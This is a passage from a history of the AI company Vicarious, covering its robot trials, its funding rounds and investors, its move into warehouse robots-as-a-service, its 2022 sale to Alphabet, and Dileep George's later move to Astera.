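The team then tried five of the learned concepts on two robots. A UR5 arm succeeded in more than 90% of trials, and an older Baxter robot in about 70%. The UR5 failed because objects slipped, while Baxter's failures also came from its blurry camera and imprecise movements. But the researchers had set up each scene so that the program already gave the right answer in the system's internal simulation. The trials therefore tested whether the robots could carry out a correct plan, and they give little evidence of how often the system would form one in an unfamiliar room.

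The work on the 546 ideas had a similar limit. The researchers had written a program by hand for each idea, so they knew that their instructions could express all of them. They had also designed the instructions themselves, and they assumed that the system had already learned to see and to predict how objects move. Its world was a tabletop on which objects only slid and stopped when they hit something. The system found the programs from impressively few examples, but people had done much of the work of deciding which ideas it could represent.

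### The rise of deep learning

Less than two months after the Series A, a large, deep convolutional neural network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled images. Its top five guesses omitted the correct label about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Much of the field soon moved to deep learning.

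George was not persuaded that this was the way to AGI. In 2020, he and his colleagues compared each deep network to an animal evolved for its own niche, like a frog that is very good at catching flies. They wrote that every new task needed either a laboriously labelled dataset or enormous amounts of trial and error, and that the results were brittle. They expected AGI to combine neural networks with generative models, causal reasoning and program search.

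The criticism that neural networks are narrow has held up poorly. In 2026 the leading AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are large neural networks, and a single one can write software, discuss a legal contract and describe a photograph. Their developers achieved this breadth mostly by training them on vast amounts of data, with far less built-in structure than George thought necessary. His point about efficiency has held up better, since these models train on much more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

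George and his colleagues had also argued that high scores are the wrong measure, because a specialised system will probably beat a general one at any given task. That is reasonable, but it means a general system has to be shown to work across many kinds of task. RCN could handle several kinds of question about an image, but its best-known results were on letters and digits. Vicarious never published a system that combined its vision, planning and concept learning and handled a wide range of unrelated tasks.

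George has since returned to RCN as a theory of the brain. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind used it to propose what the different layers of cells in the visual cortex compute. When they gave the model an image that makes people see a coloured circle that isn't there, it filled in the missing outline and then the colour. They also made testable predictions about how particular layers of cells should respond.

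## Later funding, the turn to robotics and the sale to Alphabet

Vicarious raised most of its money after Good Ventures invested. Between 2014 and 2017 it announced another $102 million, counting only rounds with published amounts, and it later claimed to have raised more than $250 million in total. Over the same years it changed from a research company with no product in sight to a supplier of warehouse robots. In 2022 it sold its business to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

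### The investors of 2014 and 2015

Vicarious raised a $40 million Series B in March 2014, its first large round after the Series A. Formation 8, a venture firm co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, led the round. The Washington Times (2014) named Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of the rocket company SpaceX, and the actor Ashton Kutcher among the investors. Thiel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla also took part, according to Vicarious (2020). A Facebook spokesman said that Zuckerberg's investment was personal.

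Two months earlier, Google had bought the AI company DeepMind, reportedly for $400 million. This gave investors a recent example of a research company that sold for a high price while its main goal was still far off. Phoenix said Vicarious would not make a profit any time soon. The company kept its exact address secret for fear of spies and hackers.

In April 2014, four more technology founders invested in the same round: Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Jerry Yang of Yahoo, Janus Friis of Skype and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Vicarious didn't disclose the amount, but Phoenix told TechCrunch that it was not "angel-sized", which presumably means it was more than individuals usually invest in a young company.

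In *Elon Musk*, Weiss (2014) quoted Musk telling CNBC that he had invested in Vicarious and DeepMind because "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on," not to make a return. Musk thought AI might turn out to be dangerous, and mentioned the *Terminator* films. When the presenters asked what he could do about the danger, he said he didn't know.

Musk's investment makes some sense as a way of staying informed. Vicarious published little at the time, and a shareholder might hear about a breakthrough long before outsiders did. But his money also helped the company move faster towards what he feared, and watching the work would not have let him stop it. He is not among the directors and advisers on Vicarious's website.

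The next investors had a commercial use for the technology. In November 2014 the venture arm of ABB, a Swiss maker of industrial robots, joined a $12 million round. Shepard (2014) reported that ABB's share was less than $10 million. ABB had more than 250,000 robots in use worldwide, and software that made them more adaptable could have made them more valuable to customers.

Samsung and Wipro, an Indian technology services company, then invested in the spring, apparently of 2015. Phoenix told Bloomberg that each had invested "millions" but less than $20 million (*Samsung, Wipro Follow Jeff Bezos in Funding AI Startup Vicarious*). Vicarious wanted these partnerships to help turn its research into products, though it still called its technology "a very long-term bet".

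### The Khosla round and the $250 million total

The last round with a published amount was a $50 million Series C led by Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's firm. Vicarious announced it on July 25, 2017 (VentureBeat, 2017). The company's own item about the round, *Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty* (2020), is labeled "Posted February 2020". Its items about the 2014 rounds have the same label, so that is almost certainly when they all went up on the website.

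Sven Strohband, the chief technology officer of Khosla Ventures, joined Vicarious's board. Some earlier investors also put in more money, but Phoenix would not name them. Good Ventures may have been one of them.

| Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | About $1 million to $5 million | Founders Fund, Moskovitz and others |
| August 2012 | $15 million | Good Ventures LLC, Founders Fund and others |
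| March 2014 | $40 million | Formation 8, Zuckerberg, Musk and others |
| April 2014 | Undisclosed | Bezos, Yang, Friis, Benioff |
| November 2014 | $12 million | ABB and others |
| Spring 2015 | Undisclosed, under $20 million each | Samsung, Wipro |
| July 2017 | $50 million | Khosla Ventures and others |

The three largest rounds add up to $105 million. The ABB round brings that to $117 million, and an early round of $5 million would make it $122 million, the same total given in Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* (2017). This suggests that the Axios total is the sum of the published amounts and includes nothing for Samsung, Wipro or the group with Bezos.

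The early round may have been smaller than $5 million. VentureBeat reported that Vicarious had raised $56 million before the ABB round, which leaves about $1 million for all funding before the Series A. Another report from 2014 put the 2010 investment at $1.2 million. With either figure, the discrepancy is much smaller than the $128 million gap between Axios's figure and the "over $250M" that Vicarious later claimed on its website.

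Investments by Samsung and Wipro account for less than $40 million of that gap, so at least $88 million came from elsewhere. The group that included Bezos could have supplied part of it in 2014, but VentureBeat still put the total at about $120 million in July 2017. If that figure was roughly complete, most of the missing money arrived later.

The Spanish start-up database's entry, *Vicarious*, lists several financings without amounts, including a convertible, which is usually a loan that can turn into shares. Two of the financings fall between the Khosla round and the sale. EquityZen's *Sign Up Today and Learn More About Vicarious Stock*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, gives a total of $184 million, which could be an accurate figure from before the last funding arrived.

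The best evidence would be a Form D, the notice American companies generally file with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately. VentureBeat mentioned a filing with the commission for the $12 million round, probably a Form D, but none has turned up for the later money. News reports of the 2022 sale repeated the $250 million without a breakdown, so it is the company's own figure, and about half of it remains unexplained.

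### From research to warehouse robots

In January 2015, Phoenix was still talking about robots of the distant future. He told Mangalindan (*In development*, 2015) that AI could help with jobs too dangerous for people, such as cleaning up the Fukushima reactor, treating Ebola patients or building on Mars. By the time of the Khosla round, his examples were packing warehouse orders and helping to prepare food. He told Axios that Vicarious was about to start field tests with customers and that the $50 million would be enough to develop a commercial product.

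Axios reported that sceptics distrusted the company because it had published few papers and released no product in seven years. Phoenix replied that Vicarious had always meant to sell products but had to do a lot of applied research first. The record mostly supports him, since robotics had been part of the plan from the company's launch.

Robots were also a sensible place to use the research. Khosla pointed out that robots had been dexterous enough for many tasks for over a decade, but depended on expensive hand-written software and high-precision parts. A robot arm that picks up a bottle by repeating a fixed movement will miss if the bottle is five centimetres to the left. Software that can find the bottle and plan a new movement would let the same arm pick it up. In its announcement of the round, Vicarious quoted George as saying that cause and effect and uncertainty are very important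 in robotics. The company had worked on cause and effect in its video-game research.

By 2020, Vicarious was offering robots-as-a-service, supplying working robots for a continuing fee instead of selling them. In an interview with the business publication PYMNTS, Phoenix compared buying an ordinary factory robot to buying a computer in 1965, because in both cases a specialist firm spent a year building a machine that could do only one thing. A company with a rush of holiday orders could instead use Vicarious's robots for the season and then return them.

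Phoenix said the company had used one AI library to package dog toys and makeup, assemble circuit-board components, stack boxes on pallets, sort objects into bins and tend large metalworking machines. He also thought the pandemic had helped, because people were buying more online and employers wanted their workers further apart.

Pitney Bowes, a large American logistics company, was the customer Vicarious described in most detail. The company had trouble predicting how many temporary workers would turn up, and competition from nearby warehouses was pushing up wages. It brought in Vicarious when a new client hired it to pack subscription boxes. Vicarious' *Providing 3PLs With A Competitive Edge* (2020) reports that the robots took items from disordered bins and placed them in moving boxes. It says they handled about 15 new products and 200 combinations every month, and that the cost per unit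 fell by about 35% within a few months.

This job was harder than moving identical parts along a fixed path, and the changing products were a fair test of whether the robots could adapt. But the figures come from a sales document, which doesn't give the original cost or the number of boxes packed. Vicarious also designed a new workflow for the warehouse, which may account for some of the savings. It kept technical advisers on site, so the robots evidently still needed a good deal of human help.

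Pitney Bowes paid nothing up front and instead paid a fee for each piece the robots handled. This made the robots easy to try, but Vicarious had to pay for development, installation and maintenance and recover the money through fees, so each new installation cost it money before earning any. This may be one reason the company needed so much more funding after 2017.

Vicarious' *Bring intelligent automation to your business* reported that a second customer, Case Mason, had cut its labour hours for packing kits by 80%, but its cost by only 25%. The cost probably fell less because Case Mason now had to pay for the robots.

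Vicarious did not publish its revenue, so it is hard to tell how large the business became. A rival's deal shows how much a customer like Pitney Bowes, Vicarious's best known, could be worth. In March 2022, a month before Vicarious was sold, Ambi Robotics (2022) announced that Pitney Bowes would pay $23 million over four years for its parcel-sorting robots, which Ambi, like Vicarious, provided as a service. The deal does not show that Pitney Bowes was unhappy with Vicarious, because sorting parcels is a different job from packing subscription boxes.

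The company still described AGI as its goal. The roadmap on its website began with industrial applications, went on to AI for robots and general-purpose robots, and ended with "Human-Level AI". Vicarious compared this plan with Amazon's growth from a bookstore and SpaceX's path from launching satellites to a colony on Mars.

The comparison with Amazon is only partly convincing. Selling books taught Amazon to take orders and ship goods, which it needed to do to sell everything else. Packing boxes could give Vicarious income and practice with unfamiliar objects, but it is less clear that this would teach a machine to reason about law or medicine. Engineers who kept a customer's packing line running also had less time to work on general intelligence.

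### The sale to Alphabet

In April 2022, Intrinsic, which makes software for industrial robots, agreed to buy Vicarious's business. Intrinsic had spent five years inside X, Alphabet's division for ambitious research projects, before becoming a separate Alphabet company in 2021.

The deal split Vicarious's staff between two Alphabet companies. Intrinsic announced that Phoenix would join it with a team of engineers, roboticists and business staff, while George would join DeepMind with a smaller team. George later wrote on his website that the robotics business had merged with Intrinsic and that the research team had joined DeepMind to work towards AGI.

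The split seems to have suited Vicarious, which by then had one group serving warehouses and another studying general intelligence, because Alphabet owned a suitable unit for each. Jack Clark, however, called the arrangement "slightly strange" in *Import AI 293*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. The split also ended the plan in the roadmap, under which a single company would use its robotics business to reach human-level AI.

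Alphabet and Vicarious did not disclose the sale price. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) noted this, and TechCrunch's coverage of Intrinsic four years later still gave no figure. The price can't be inferred from the $250 million that Vicarious had raised, because a company can sell for much more or much less than its investors put in.

No public source reports whether Good Ventures made or lost money, and the sale price alone would not be enough to tell. Venture investors usually have a right to get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything, and later investors sometimes rank ahead of earlier ones. If that was true at Vicarious, a hypothetical price of $150 million could have gone entirely to later investors and left nothing for Good Ventures, while a hypothetical price of $1 billion could have given it a large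 profit. The venture firm DCVC, which first invested in 2014, lists the sale as an "exit", which means only that its investment ended.

### What happened to the business and the founders

After the deal closed, Phoenix became Intrinsic's chief product and revenue officer. Staff also joined from Akasha Imaging, a maker of robot vision systems that Vicarious had recently bought. Intrinsic planned to have the combined team build a software platform that would give robot programmers and automation installers better tools. Vicarious had instead run robots for warehouses and taken responsibility for the whole job.

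Intrinsic later laid off 40 employees, less than a month after it took on a team from the software developer Open Robotics, according to Victor's *Alphabet Job Cuts Widen to Robotics Subsidiary*. It is not known how many of them had come from Vicarious. Phoenix left after about a year, and Zonebourse's *David Phoenix* lists him as a partner at the venture capital firm Fifty Years since 2023.

Intrinsic kept working on the problem Vicarious had tried to solve, making robots useful when the task keeps changing. In a November article on Intrinsic's joint venture with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, Fortune (2025) reported that robots were still best suited to fixed tasks. Changing what they did was difficult and expensive, so factories that needed flexibility often preferred human workers. Phoenix had made a similar point about robots five years earlier.

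In February 2026, Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google. Intrinsic remained a distinct unit but would work closely with Google DeepMind and use Google's Gemini models, according to TechCrunch's *Alphabet-owned robotics software company Intrinsic joins Google*. Those models are large neural networks, the approach George had long doubted. TechCentral.ie's *Alphabet buys back robotics company Intrinsic* (2026) described the move as bringing the unit back in-house, again without giving a price.

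The move could have brought the two halves of Vicarious closer together, but George left Google DeepMind that month. On 25 February 2026 he joined Astera, a nonprofit research organization, as head of AI. Astera's co-founder, McCaleb, announced the appointment in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) and promised more than $1 billion over ten years for the work. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who had led Vicarious's research on teaching robots from pairs of pictures, moved with George as research lead.

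McCaleb's case for the programme resembles the one Vicarious made in 2012. He argued that the brain learns from far fewer examples than today's AI, and that the field is neglecting other approaches because companies put most of their money into making one kind of neural network larger. He also claimed that current systems can't keep to a goal through a long series of actions. This is doubtful, because by late 2026 the best models often finished software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

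McCaleb also gave a reason that the investors of 2012 did not. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that AI systems keep to human values in new situations, and he thinks brain-inspired systems might be "more naturally aligned" with how people think. He did not explain why that would make them safe, given that some people are dangerous.

George now has fewer commercial pressures than he had at Vicarious. According to Astera's *Neuro-AI*, its researchers do not have to raise money, make a profit or publish results. In 2011 he had allowed fifteen years for human-like intelligence, and that period ended at almost the same time as he joined Astera to continue looking for it in the brain.
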